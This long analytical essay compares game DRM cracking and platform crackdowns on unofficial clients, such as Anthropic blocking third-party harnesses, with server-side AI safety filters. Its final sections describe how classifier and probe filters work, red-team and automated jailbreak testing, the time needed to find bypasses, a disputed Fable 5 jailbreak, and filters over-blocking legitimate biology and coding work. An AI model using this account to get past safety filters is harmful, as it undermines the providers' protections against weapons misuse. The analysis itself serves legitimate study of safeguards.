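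These measures hadn't restored Denuvo's earlier record by late September 2026. Outlook Respawn reported around May that Irdeto had failed to stop the method. In late August the group DenuvOwO, the main source of bypasses, released new versions of its bypasses for three games, including 2K's *WWE 2K26*, according to PlayGround.ru's *DenuvOwO обновили гипервизор-взломы для Crimson Desert Enhanced*. The new versions suggest that updates to the games or to Denuvo were breaking the old ones, but the group was keeping up.

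Traditional cracks, which appeal to more people because they don't require users to weaken Windows security, also became more frequent. *Resident Evil Requiem* lost its protection completely in just over a month. PlayGround.ru's *Статистика* credits voices38 with either 33 or 39 games between October 2025 and early August 2026, an average of at least one every nine days. In September he released five in one day, as Van der Sar reported in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*.

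The lawsuit in that title led the group DenuvOwO to disband, which the technical updates hadn't done. Denuvo filed it on 14 September against voices38, whose identity it doesn't know. DenuvOwO wasn't sued, but it disbanded within two weeks, having released bypasses for more than 60 games. Sobiraj (2026), in *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an*, expected no more from this group but didn't assume that the bypasses were over. One forum user believed that every release included the source code, which would make it fairly easy for somebody else to continue. Another group, RUNE, has also learned to defeat Denuvo.

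### What a few weeks are worth

William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, estimated how much money Denuvo saves publishers. He studied 86 games that used it on Steam, the largest shop for PC games, between 2014 and 2022. Publishers rarely disclose weekly sales, so he used the numbers of user reviews and active players as proxies.

Comparing cracked games with uncracked ones would be misleading if the two groups differed in other ways. Volckmann therefore relied on what he called "the randomness with which Denuvo is cracked", as quoted by TweakTown. Some games were cracked within days and others lasted for months, partly because of luck and the crackers' free time. If the timing is close to random, games cracked late show roughly what games cracked early would have earned if their protection had lasted longer.

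Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* reports that a crack in the first week cost a game about 20 percent of its revenue, and a crack after six weeks cost about 5 percent. A crack after twelve weeks made practically no difference because the game had little revenue left to lose. Slashdot puts the average loss at 19 percent, while heise online's *Games* reports a mean of 15 percent and a median of 20 percent over the first twelve weeks.

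These numbers are approximate. Crackers may go for the most eagerly awaited games first, so the timing of cracks may not be random. Reviews and player counts may not track sales equally well in every week. All 86 games used Denuvo, so comparing them can't show how many customers refused to buy because of Denuvo itself. The study also ends before the bypasses, which probably attract fewer people than an ordinary crack because of the security risk, so a bypass on release day may cost a publisher less than 20 percent.

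A simple formula captures the pattern. Let *d* be the share of revenue that a publisher loses if somebody breaks the lock at release, and let *r* be the fraction of that loss that remains after each week of delay. The loss from a break in week *t* is then

loss = d × r^t

If *d* is 20 percent and the loss at week six is 5 percent, then *r*^6 is 5/20, or 0.25, and *r* is about 0.79. The loss shrinks by about a fifth each week and halves every three weeks. At week twelve the formula gives 20 × 0.25 × 0.25, or 1.25 percent, which fits Volckmann's finding that a crack makes almost no difference by then.

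For a game that would earn $100 million with an unbroken lock, the losses look like this:

| Week in which the lock breaks | Loss if the harm fades (r ≈ 0.79) | Loss if it doesn't fade (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 million | $20 million |
| 3 | $10 million | $20 million |
| 6 | $5 million | $20 million |
| 12 | $1.25 million | $20 million |
| 24 | $0.08 million | $20 million |

In the fading case, the first week of protection is worth about $4.1 million and the thirteenth about $260,000. McNally reports that Denuvo charges by subscription and that publishers often remove it a couple of months after launch, which the formula suggests is the right decision. Volckmann likewise concluded that publishers could remove it at that stage with minimal losses, and might win over some customers who dislike DRM.

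The right-hand column is for information whose value doesn't fade. A leaked medical record may embarrass a patient as much next year as it would today. If *r* is 1, the loss is the same whether a lock lasts an hour or 24 weeks, because the lock only delays it. Preventing the loss would take a lock that never breaks.

That is a little too pessimistic about delay, for two reasons. The formula assumes that all the harm happens at once, when the lock breaks. If a break instead does a steady amount of damage every week, each week of delay avoids a week's damage, although the damage after the break still happens. People can also use the time to prepare. If a manufacturer keeps a flaw in its door locks secret for six months and replaces the locks in the meantime, the secret does much less harm when it gets out, which brings *r* below 1.

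### What a lock on an AI model could buy

Most commercial AI models never leave their providers' servers, so the first assumption of the darknet argument doesn't apply to their weights. The assumption does apply if a company encrypts a model and ships it inside a phone app or installs it on a customer's machines, because the device has to decrypt the weights to use them. Denuvo's record suggests that somebody will eventually extract the weights, though it gives little idea of when, and everyone could then use a single published copy.

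The value of a temporary lock depends on what the company fears. If it fears that rivals will use the model without paying, a delay of some months could be worth a great deal, because a model loses commercial value as better ones replace it. A lock that holds until the successor comes out protects most of that value. The same reasoning applies to most of the commercial rules in a usage policy.

Rules against serious harm are closer to the right-hand column of the table. A model that can help somebody design a biological weapon this year will be able to give the same help in five years, even if it is outdated in other respects. A lock on a copy of that model only postpones the harm unless governments, laboratories and others use the delay to reduce it, such as by developing vaccines or screening orders for dangerous DNA.

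The bypasses also suggest that a company shouldn't rely on one design for everything it ships. Denuvo held up for years while each game needed its own crack. Once crackers had a method that worked on nearly every game, they broke the protection on almost the whole catalogue within about five months.

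## What happens when a platform shuts out unofficial clients?

An online service can break an unofficial client at almost any time, because the client is useless without the service's servers. Its developers can often repair it within days, so the service has to keep breaking it. Companies that make unofficial clients usually stop after a few rounds or a lawyer's letter, while volunteers may carry on for years. In 2026 Anthropic had a similar contest with the developers of harnesses that ran on its flat-rate subscriptions. The dispute was mostly about how much people paid for Claude and had little to do with what they used it for.

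### How a server recognises its own client

A server can't inspect the program at the other end of a connection, so it has to work out which program it is from the messages it receives.

The simplest clue to which program sent a request is a header, a short line of text at the start of the request that can give the program's name and version. Headers are easy to fake because anyone can record what the official client sends and make another program send the same thing.

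A company can also hide a secret key in its client and have the client sign each request with it. Imitating such a client takes more skill, but the key is on every user's computer, like the key in a video player, so somebody can eventually find it or reuse the code that signs with it.

A server can detect a careless imitation of the official client by its behaviour. The official client may report errors, fetch its settings at startup and send requests in a characteristic order, and the server can look for clients that don't. Developers can copy all of this, but doing so is tedious because they don't know which details the server checks, and the company can change the checks without announcing it. Behavioural checks also wrongly flag some customers who use the official client in unusual ways.

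Attestation is much harder to copy because it relies on a private key that the manufacturer locks inside a protected part of each phone's hardware. When an app connects, the server sends it a random number. The phone signs that number together with a statement of which app and operating system it is running, and the server checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. An imitator can't reuse a recorded exchange, because the server will send a different number next time and only a genuine chip can sign it.

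### AOL and Microsoft, 1999

In July 1999 Microsoft launched MSN Messenger, a chat program that could also exchange messages with users of AOL Instant Messenger (AIM), then the leading chat service. Microsoft's programmers had worked out how to connect to AOL's servers by studying the official program's traffic. AOL blocked MSN Messenger almost immediately, Microsoft released a fix, and the two companies kept repeating this cycle for months.

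David Auerbach, a programmer on Microsoft's side, later described how AOL beat Microsoft. The official AIM program had a buffer overflow, a bug that let an oversized message spill into the program's memory and run as code. AOL began exploiting this bug by having its server send an oversized message with a few instructions that made the official program send back a particular reply. Microsoft's program didn't have the bug, so it never ran the instructions or sent the reply. Microsoft could have worked out that reply and faked it, but AOL could send different instructions the next day.

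A Microsoft employee then tried to publicise the security hole under a false name, and the researcher he wrote to traced the email back to Microsoft. In November 1999 Microsoft dropped the AIM connection.

AOL had less success against volunteers. The free chat program Gaim, later renamed Pidgin, kept connecting to AIM for most of the time until the service closed in 2017. At one stage, AOL's server required clients to send a checksum of an arbitrary section of the official program's code, so the volunteers computed it from a real copy.

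### Reddit's price, 2023

For years Reddit, the discussion site, let other developers build apps on its API. Each app identified itself with its own key, so Reddit did not have to detect imitations of its official client. On 1 July 2023 it began charging $0.24 per thousand requests. Apollo, a popular iPhone app, was making about seven billion requests a month, which at the new price would have cost its developer, Christian Selig, about $1.7 million a month, or $20 million a year.

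Selig closed Apollo on 30 June, and several other well-known apps shut down at the same time. Thousands of Reddit communities had closed for two days in protest, but Reddit kept the price. It exempted some apps for people with disabilities, and a few others survived by charging their users a subscription.

Some users kept the discontinued apps running. Reddit still gave small developers a free allowance, so these users modified the apps to work with a personal key, which made each user look like a small developer. This was fiddly enough that it probably did Reddit very little harm. Most people moved to the official app or stopped using Reddit on their phones.

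### Apple and Beeper Mini, 2023

Apple offers iMessage only on its own devices. On 5 December 2023 the start-up Beeper released Beeper Mini, an Android app that connected directly to Apple's servers using a method a high-school student had discovered. Apple blocked the app three days later, saying it used fake credentials and put users' security and privacy at risk.

To register with iMessage, a device has to supply data that identifies it as a genuine Apple product. Beeper had been registering large numbers of people with the same data, which made them easy for Apple to spot. Beeper restored part of the service within days, and Apple interfered again. Beeper then asked users to supply the data from their own Macs. Its last fix, shortly before Christmas, required a Mac or an old jailbroken iPhone, which few Android owners had. Beeper announced that it wouldn't respond if Apple blocked this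 too, because customers would not rely on a chat app that kept failing. It published its code so that others could continue the work.

Apple shut out Beeper by making it unreliable for a few weeks. It didn't need to demand attestation from every device, which might have cut off owners of older Macs that lack the necessary chip.

### YouTube and its many clients

YouTube's fight against unofficial clients has lasted much longer. These clients include yt-dlp, a video downloader descended from youtube-dl, which the record industry tried to remove from the code-sharing site GitHub in 2020. Others are viewing apps such as NewPipe and modified versions of YouTube's own Android app.

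YouTube's web player includes code that transforms a value in the video's address. If a client returns the wrong result, YouTube makes the download extremely slow. yt-dlp gets the right result by fetching the code from the official player and running it. YouTube changes the code often, and yt-dlp's volunteers usually catch up within days. By November 2025 the code had become so complex that yt-dlp needed a separate JavaScript engine, the software a browser uses to run code, to handle YouTube fully.

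YouTube has also begun to require many clients to send a token proving where a request came from. On the web, a script produces the token after examining the browser. Unofficial tools can run that script in a real browser, or they can imitate an official client that doesn't yet need a token, such as YouTube's app for virtual-reality headsets. YouTube has to support many devices, including old televisions that nobody will ever update, and an unofficial tool can imitate whichever is least protected.

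Google's lawyers have been more effective against developers they could identify. YouTube Vanced, a popular modified app, shut down in March 2022 after Google threatened its developers. Another group of volunteers soon started ReVanced, which distributes only patches that users apply to their own copies of the official app.

YouTube lets people watch most videos without logging in, so it often has no account to close when it detects an unofficial client. Every request to an AI company comes from an account, usually one with a payment card attached.

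### Attestation on the web and on phones

In 2023 four Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would have brought attestation to browsers. A website could have requested a signed token from an attester, such as the maker of the operating system, to verify the visitor's device and browser. The engineers presented this as a way to detect bots and fake ad views without tracking people.

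The browser makers Mozilla, Brave and Vivaldi objected that websites could use Google's proposed token to turn away any browser the attester hadn't approved, which might include browsers that block ads. Google's engineers had suggested withholding the token at random on a small share of visits so that no site could require it, but that would have made the token less useful for catching fraud. Google dropped the proposal in November 2023 and turned to a narrower version for media embedded in Android apps.

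Phones have had attestation for years, through Google's Play Integrity and Apple's App Attest. Banks use it to refuse phones with altered software, and this stops most people. Android enthusiasts have got past it with signing keys that leaked from other devices. Google cancels those keys when it finds them, and the enthusiasts look for more. The Blu-ray licensing body similarly cancelled the keys of compromised players. Attestation also locks out some people who have good reasons for their choice of software, such as users of GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android.

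Even perfect attestation can only establish that the real app is running on a real device, not whether a person or another program is operating it. AI coding tools also run mostly on laptops and rented Linux servers, where a provider generally can't demand attestation from an ordinary program.

### Anthropic blocks the harnesses

Anthropic sells access to Claude in two main ways. Developers pay for the API by the token, a unit of text roughly a word long or shorter. Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, up to $200 for the largest individual plan at the start of 2026, and can use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, within limits. When a subscriber logs in, Claude Code receives an OAuth token, a credential that lets a program use an account without knowing the password.

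OpenCode, a rival harness with public source code, used those same credentials. VentureBeat reported that OpenCode sent headers that made Anthropic's servers treat it as Claude Code. Its users could then run an agent all night for the flat fee. One developer estimated that a month of heavy Claude Code use would have cost more than $1,000 through the API.

On 9 January 2026, Anthropic began rejecting these requests without warning. *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, a blog post by a developer who uses both tools, reports that OpenCode and several other harnesses stopped working overnight for subscribers. Users of Claude Code noticed no change, and API keys still worked in every tool.

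Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, later explained the decision by saying that the imitations produced unusual traffic without telemetry, the automatic reports a client sends about its own operation (PiunikaWeb, 2026). This made it harder for Anthropic to trace faults, set usage limits and help customers. According to VentureBeat, he also said, in effect, that users blamed Claude for bugs in other people's software. Anthropic's filters had banned some accounts by mistake, and the company reversed those bans.

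These are real inconveniences, but they don't explain why Anthropic blocked unofficial clients only on subscriptions. Anthropic welcomes customers who run OpenCode with an API key. They have the same bugs and send no more telemetry than subscribers who use it, but they pay by the token.

On the day of the block, a developer posted a patch that he thought would work "for a while". That suggests Anthropic was checking details that another program could copy.

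### New terms, lawyers and OpenClaw

In February, Anthropic revised its documentation to forbid the use of subscription credentials in any other product, tool or service. Many developers took this as a new ban, including on agents made with Anthropic's own Agent SDK, a toolkit built around Claude Code. *Anthropic's Confusing Claude Subscription Policy, Explained*, from Engineer's Codex, reports that Anthropic called the revision a clarification of existing language and promised not to cancel accounts. Shihipar added that personal experiments were fine but that anyone building a business should use an API key, though he didn't define the line between the two.

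In March, after Anthropic made legal demands of OpenCode, OpenCode's creator, Dax Raad, removed the Claude login and the imitation header. On GitHub, 540 people gave his change a thumbs-down and 18 gave it a thumbs-up. Within hours, somebody had released a plugin that restored the login, according to the blogger Owen Devereaux.

The next cut-off targeted OpenClaw, a free program that runs an AI agent continuously and lets its owner direct it through chat apps. Anthropic told customers that from 4 April their subscriptions would no longer cover outside harnesses, starting with OpenClaw, according to an email quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Claude Code Users Will Need to Pay More for OpenClaw*. Subscribers could still connect an outside harness if they paid for its use separately.

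This time Anthropic openly gave capacity as the reason. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said in Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) that "our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". He said Anthropic was prioritizing customers of its own products and API.

One user had already asked in January why Anthropic should care which client subscribers choose, since their usage limits are the same either way. Part of the answer is that an agent running day and night uses up an allowance that most people leave half unused. An agent also resends the whole conversation to the model at every step. A provider can save much of the work by caching the part it has already processed, but only if the new request starts with exactly the same text as the last. Anthropic designed Claude Code around this, while OpenClaw and similar tools often missed these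 savings, as Cherny pointed out. The same amount of text could therefore cost Anthropic more when it came from an outside tool.

Estimates of the cost vary a lot. The Next Web (2026) put one OpenClaw agent's use at $1,000 to $5,000 a day in API prices. That would come to at least $30,000 a month, which the plans' limits would surely have stopped, so it can't have been typical of subscribers. *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown* gives $1,000 to $5,800 for a subscriber on the $200 plan who runs agents in a loop, which is easier to believe. API prices include Anthropic's profit, so its actual costs were lower.

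### The credit that never started

On 13 May Anthropic announced that outside tools could return. From 15 June, each subscriber would get a monthly credit for automated use, worth $20 on the cheapest paid plan and up to $200 on the largest individual one. VentureBeat (2026) called this a major reversal of the April ban.

The credit was less generous than it sounded. The Decoder's *Claude subscriptions get separate budgets for programmatic use* reported that Anthropic would charge it at full API prices, and that it would also cover automated use of Anthropic's own tools, which had previously drawn on the much larger subscription allowance. Theo Browne, a developer with a popular YouTube channel, told users of outside tools to expect 25 times less for their money. That would be about right for somebody who had been getting $5,000 of use out of a $200 plan, but a light user might hardly have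 noticed the change.

### Google bans accounts and OpenAI opens the door

Google was harsher at first. In February 2026, it restricted the accounts of people who had connected OpenClaw to Antigravity, its AI coding tool. According to VentureBeat, Varun Mohan, an engineer at Google DeepMind, blamed "malicious usage" that had slowed the service for others. Google's terms forbid accessing the service through other companies' software, according to a reply in the forum thread *Account Restricted Without WARNING*.

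Many of those affected were paying customers who hadn't known about the rule. Wilson0910 wrote in *Antigravity service disabled* that he was paying $249.99 a month and thought he was just using a different interface. Another subscriber said that OpenClaw had switched to his Antigravity login without telling him. A third, in *Please stop banning paid Antigravity subscribers for using OpenClaw (Error 403)*, asked why Google didn't slow down heavy users instead, since it already had usage limits to do that. He added that serious abusers go through thousands of disposable free accounts and wouldn't care about losing one.

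Google quickly backed down, posting on 27 February that it was "welcoming back everyone" whose account it had restricted for using third-party tools (DeepakNess, 2026). But it didn't get OpenClaw back as a partner. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, had called the bans "draconian" and said he would probably remove support for Antigravity (Business Today, 2026).

OpenAI saw an opportunity in Anthropic's January block. About a day later, OpenCode's developers released a version that let people use their ChatGPT subscriptions, with OpenAI's permission. OpenAI later made similar arrangements with the harnesses OpenHands and RooCode, and in February it hired Steinberger. When Anthropic announced its credit in May, OpenAI offered new business customers two free months of Codex, its own coding agent. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* described this as the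 opposite approach "at least for now", because OpenAI also has to pay for computing power and may not want to subsidise other companies' harnesses forever.

Developers who objected to Anthropic's policy had two main complaints. The first was that it came without warning, breaking automated systems that some companies depended on and leaving small teams, many of them unpaid, to rewrite their software. The second was lock-in. Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) argued that Anthropic had little reason to fix Claude Code's bugs while subscribers couldn't use their plans with a better harness. The investor Tan, in *Anthropic's War on Its Own Power Users*, compared the bans to the record industry's losing fight against file sharing.

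Tan's comparison doesn't quite work, because Anthropic can refuse the next request, while a record company couldn't take back a copied song. The lock-in complaint is stronger, though subscribers who dislike Claude Code can still pay API prices or move to OpenAI, as some did.

### Where the dispute stands now

Anthropic never introduced the May credit. On 15 June it announced in *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) that it was pausing the credit, and that use of the Agent SDK and third-party apps would still count toward ordinary subscription limits. In October it added monthly API credits to its larger plans but did not change that arrangement.

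Anthropic's rules for developers are stricter. *Legal and compliance* still forbids them to offer a Claude login in their own products or to send requests through their users' subscriptions, and Anthropic reserves the right to enforce this without notice. A platform may let its users sign in to Claude Code with their own subscriptions only if the copy of Claude Code is unmodified.

The two statements are hard to reconcile. The third-party apps in the June announcement are probably those built on the Agent SDK, since The Decoder described the paused credit in those terms. Harnesses that send their own requests seem to get different treatment. Invidious Musings reported that logging in to one called Pi in July brought up a warning that Anthropic would charge for its use by the token, on top of the subscription. So Anthropic can recognise at least some outside harnesses and charge for their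 use instead of blocking them.

In November it began testing another arrangement. TMTPost's *Claude关联计费测试上线，第三方应用AI消费能“按需结算* reports that customers can now connect a third-party app to their own Claude account and pay for what the app uses, without handing over an API key. They can cap their monthly spending on the app, and if the app is still in testing, they must set a cap of $50 or less.

### Protecting a price and preventing harm

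Almost none of this enforcement kept anyone from a dangerous capability. Anyone who paid API prices could use Anthropic's models in OpenCode and OpenClaw throughout, with the same usage policy and trained refusals as in Claude Code.

One block in January did concern who was using Claude, though it too protected Anthropic's business. Employees of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, lost access to Claude in Cursor, a commercial code editor. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. An xAI co-founder told staff that Cursor had described the block as a new Anthropic policy towards major competitors.

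The 2026 dispute is therefore weak evidence about rules against serious misuse. A subscriber who loses a discount can pay more, switch to another company or put up with Claude Code, so a modest obstacle changes what most people do. Someone whom Anthropic has banned for writing malware has no permitted way back and may be willing to go to much more trouble to regain access.

### Who gives up, and when

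AI companies can probably break any unofficial client they choose to, as AOL, Apple and Anthropic all did, but they will have to keep paying engineers to do it. The unofficial client will usually work on some days and not others, which may be enough to enforce a billing rule.

Businesses will usually comply before volunteers do. Beeper gave up in under three weeks, and OpenCode removed its Claude login after a legal demand. A business has a known address for legal demands and customers who expect its product to work reliably, while a volunteer who publishes a plugin may have neither. If the volunteer stops, someone else can copy the code. Cerulean Studios, the small company behind the chat program Trillian, was an exception. In 2002, it kept repairing its connection to AIM while AOL kept breaking it.

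An AI company can punish users more easily than YouTube can, because it can close their paid accounts. Google's retreat in February shows that a company can hurt itself by closing the accounts of good customers when a competitor is offering to take them.

Better client checks won't be enough either, because a harness can start the real, unmodified Claude Code and feed it instructions. The server then receives requests from a genuine client, and only the pace and pattern of those requests could reveal that no person was typing the instructions.

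## Do filters on the provider's servers hold up better than locks on the user's machine?

So far, filters on the provider's servers have held up better. Experts have found ways past the filters on hosted AI models, but the best-defended models took them many hours, and the provider can then repair the filter for everyone at once. The main drawback is for honest users, because a stricter filter also blocks more harmless requests. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which tests its own filters and has an obvious interest in the results.

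### The layers on a hosted model

Trained refusals and server-side filters work the same way whether a request comes from the provider's own app, a wrapper or an unofficial client. So does later monitoring, in which the provider searches its stored records for misuse it missed.

The provider's app does add one protection that other clients may lack. It sends the model a system prompt, written instructions that accompany each conversation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 reports a test of the model with the filters switched off. Anthropic sent it harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages. Through the API with no system prompt, 94.67 percent of its responses were harmless. With the system prompt from claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, 99.53 percent were. The share of harmful responses fell from about one in 19 to about one in 210.

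Anthropic graded strictly, counting some answers that discouraged illegal drug use as failures because they contained practical detail. But the worse figure still applies to a wrapper that sends no safety instructions of its own, and such a wrapper depends more on the filters.

Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers. Each has a "constitution", a written description of what the model may help with, such as chemistry homework, and what it may not, such as making chemical weapons. Anthropic uses the constitution to generate many examples of both and trains the filter to tell them apart. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one filter for requests and another for answers.

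Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe its successor, which works in two stages. While the model is writing, a probe reads its activations, the numbers it calculates internally on the way to each word. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

P(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are numbers learned in training, and σ is a function that maps any total to a number between 0 and 1. The system averages over neighbouring words so that one alarming word doesn't stop a harmless answer. The probe adds almost no computation because the model calculates the activations anyway.

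If the probe's score is high enough, a larger classifier scores the request and the answer together. This happened for about 5.5 percent of traffic in a month-long trial. The decision depends on a weighted average of the two scores, with 55 percent of the weight on the probe's. The combination works better than either part alone because they tend to make different mistakes.

### What the provider can do that a film studio can't

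Unlike someone cracking Denuvo at home, a person trying to get past a hosted filter has no copy of it to study and can't see the score its probe gives, which stays on the server.

His attempts also leave a record. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that Anthropic keeps data from these models for 30 days, partly to find new attacks and misuse spread over several requests. Some business customers may dislike this, but the data gives Anthropic a chance to find a bypass that nobody has reported. Anthropic can then retrain the filter and close the accounts involved.

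A bypass can also make a model's answers worse, whereas a cracked game usually plays as well as the original. Cunningham and colleagues gave an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, a set of difficult science questions. It normally got 74.2 percent right, but only 49 percent under one bypass and 32.3 percent under another. The gap between the two bypasses worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

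One person can still discover a bypass and teach it to thousands. Anthropic's draft scale for rating the severity of bypasses reflects this by giving the highest "discoverability" score to a technique that anyone can find online and zero to one that takes months of specialist work. But publishing a bypass also shows it to the provider, who can block it. Someone who wants to keep using a bypass therefore has good reason not to share it, which limits how many people benefit.

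Anthropic once tried to hide a filter's existence as well as its workings. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model limited its help with developing advanced language models without telling the users affected. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Customers wouldn't accept the secrecy, and the company soon apologised and made the restriction visible. Its statement, reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, explained that a visible filter has to be harder to fool because people can probe it, so it would block more harmless requests than the hidden one had while Anthropic improved it.

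### How long does a bypass take to find?

The tests mostly look for universal jailbreaks, methods that get a model to answer most of the forbidden questions in a field. A trick that works on only one question is much less useful to someone trying to build a weapon, who needs help with many steps.

Anthropic reports that the 2025 filters cut the success rate of bypass attempts from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They also increased computing costs by 23.7 percent and refused an extra 0.38 percent of harmless requests. The company offered the public a reward for breaking the filters, and participants found one universal jailbreak.

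For the successor, Cunningham and colleagues paid testers to seek answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model graded the answers. An answer counted as harmful if it was at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The researchers called a bypass "high-risk" if it succeeded on more than five of the eight. They tested four designs, starting with their own version of the 2025 system.

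| Design | Attempts | High-risk bypasses | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter first, better one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

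Cost fell sharply, but the gain in security is less certain because there were so few bypasses. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four high-risk bypasses. If the discoveries were independent, that same rate would produce one or none by chance about one time in nine.

The improvement for honest users is also smaller than Anthropic's main figure suggests. Anthropic says refusals fell by 87 percent, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent. But when the researchers ran the 2025 design themselves, its refusal rate was 0.073 percent, so by that comparison refusals fell by about a third.

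Testers found four universal jailbreaks for the 2025 design, which took an average of 27 hours each by the testers' estimates. They found none for the final design in about 1,700 hours. The one high-risk bypass they did find took 30 hours and didn't produce sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. The reward programme also produced no universal jailbreak for the third design in the table, but according to a footnote, experts outside the programme found some using automated tools and substantial effort. A clean result may therefore reflect the testers' tools and effort as much as the filter's strength.

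The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, is a more independent source. In December 2025 it reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, though they were getting harder to find. For biological misuse, its experts needed about ten minutes to jailbreak one model and more than seven hours to jailbreak another released six months later. A lock that took seven hours to break would protect a film poorly, but a server filter that takes as long is more useful because the provider may be able to fix the flaw.

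None of these tests measured how long a bypass keeps working after someone finds it. That matters as much as how long it takes to find, especially if the person who finds it keeps it secret.

### Testing the cyber filters

Cybersecurity is harder to filter than nuclear weapons because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. A company's staff may look for a flaw in its software to fix it. Anthropic's filters for Fable 5.1 let people search for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, where attackers more often have to look.

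Before releasing Fable 5.1, Anthropic tested these filters with an automated attacker, a language model without safeguards. The attacker had 400 calls to achieve a goal such as building working ransomware. It was notified when the filters blocked it and could return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Fable 5.1 resisted the attacks about as well as Fable 5.

Anthropic also hired outside testers. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) from Fable 5.1 alone. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker asked 100 harmful questions and 100 that could serve either attack or defence. It got useful information on two questions, both from the second group.

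These are good results, but 74 hours is less than two working weeks for one person. A criminal gang or a government could spend far longer, and would have reason to, because the model behind the filters is very capable. Without safeguards, it wrote full working exploits in 245 of 250 trials on known flaws in Firefox, with some of the browser's other defences removed.

### The June 2026 export restriction

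A disputed bypass of one of these filters helped cause a worldwide shutdown. Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strict filters and was open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker claimed to have broken Fable 5's safeguards shortly after the launch, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak.

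On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees (Fortune, 2026). *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone late that night. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Egan, 2026) describes the controls as an unprecedented step.

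Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order followed a report by Amazon researchers. They had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic later found that every other model it tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Fortune also cited a cybersecurity chief executive who had seen the research and said it wasn't aimed at offensive uses.

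The bypass was probably only part of the reason for the export controls, because the administration put more weight on Anthropic's behaviour. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who blamed the company's response to concerns about the model.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked ordinary coding and debugging requests more often. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Cody (2026) argued in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. That is plausible, but Anthropic had also given the government the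 stronger safeguard it wanted.

Anthropic could withdraw its model from every customer overnight and repair it in under three weeks because the model ran only on servers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. No games publisher could have done either with copies on customers' machines. But a content filter that can recognise a dangerous request still can't identify the sender's nationality, so Anthropic couldn't apply a rule about nationality only to the people it concerned and had to shut out everybody, including Americans.

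### What stricter filters cost honest users

A classifier gives each request a score, and the provider chooses the threshold for blocking. A lower threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless work. Anthropic deliberately sets the threshold low enough to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls the range they fall in the "safety margin". It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

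The effect was most obvious in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked rather than delay the whole model by weeks or months. In August, after rewriting the constitution and retraining the filter, the company cut the number of blocked biology requests by about 85 percent. Questions about lab results or symptoms now usually get through, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still don't, so professional biologists can't use Fable 5 for much of their research.

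A blocked request usually goes to a weaker Claude model instead of being refused. This makes a mistaken block less annoying, though the user still gets less than he paid for. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) noticed that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The two models have identical weights. The cyber filters caused the difference, although the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

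Even a very accurate filter will mostly stop innocent people, because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose a filter refuses 0.05 percent of traffic, or 500 requests in every million. If ten of the million are dangerous and the filter catches them all, the other 490 refusals, or 98 percent, would be mistakes. Most customers would never notice at that rate, but the mistakes fall mainly on people who work in sensitive fields.

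Anthropic has kept strict filters for the public and let vetted professionals apply for looser ones. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the models Anthropic released in November.

### Has the ad-blocking prediction held?

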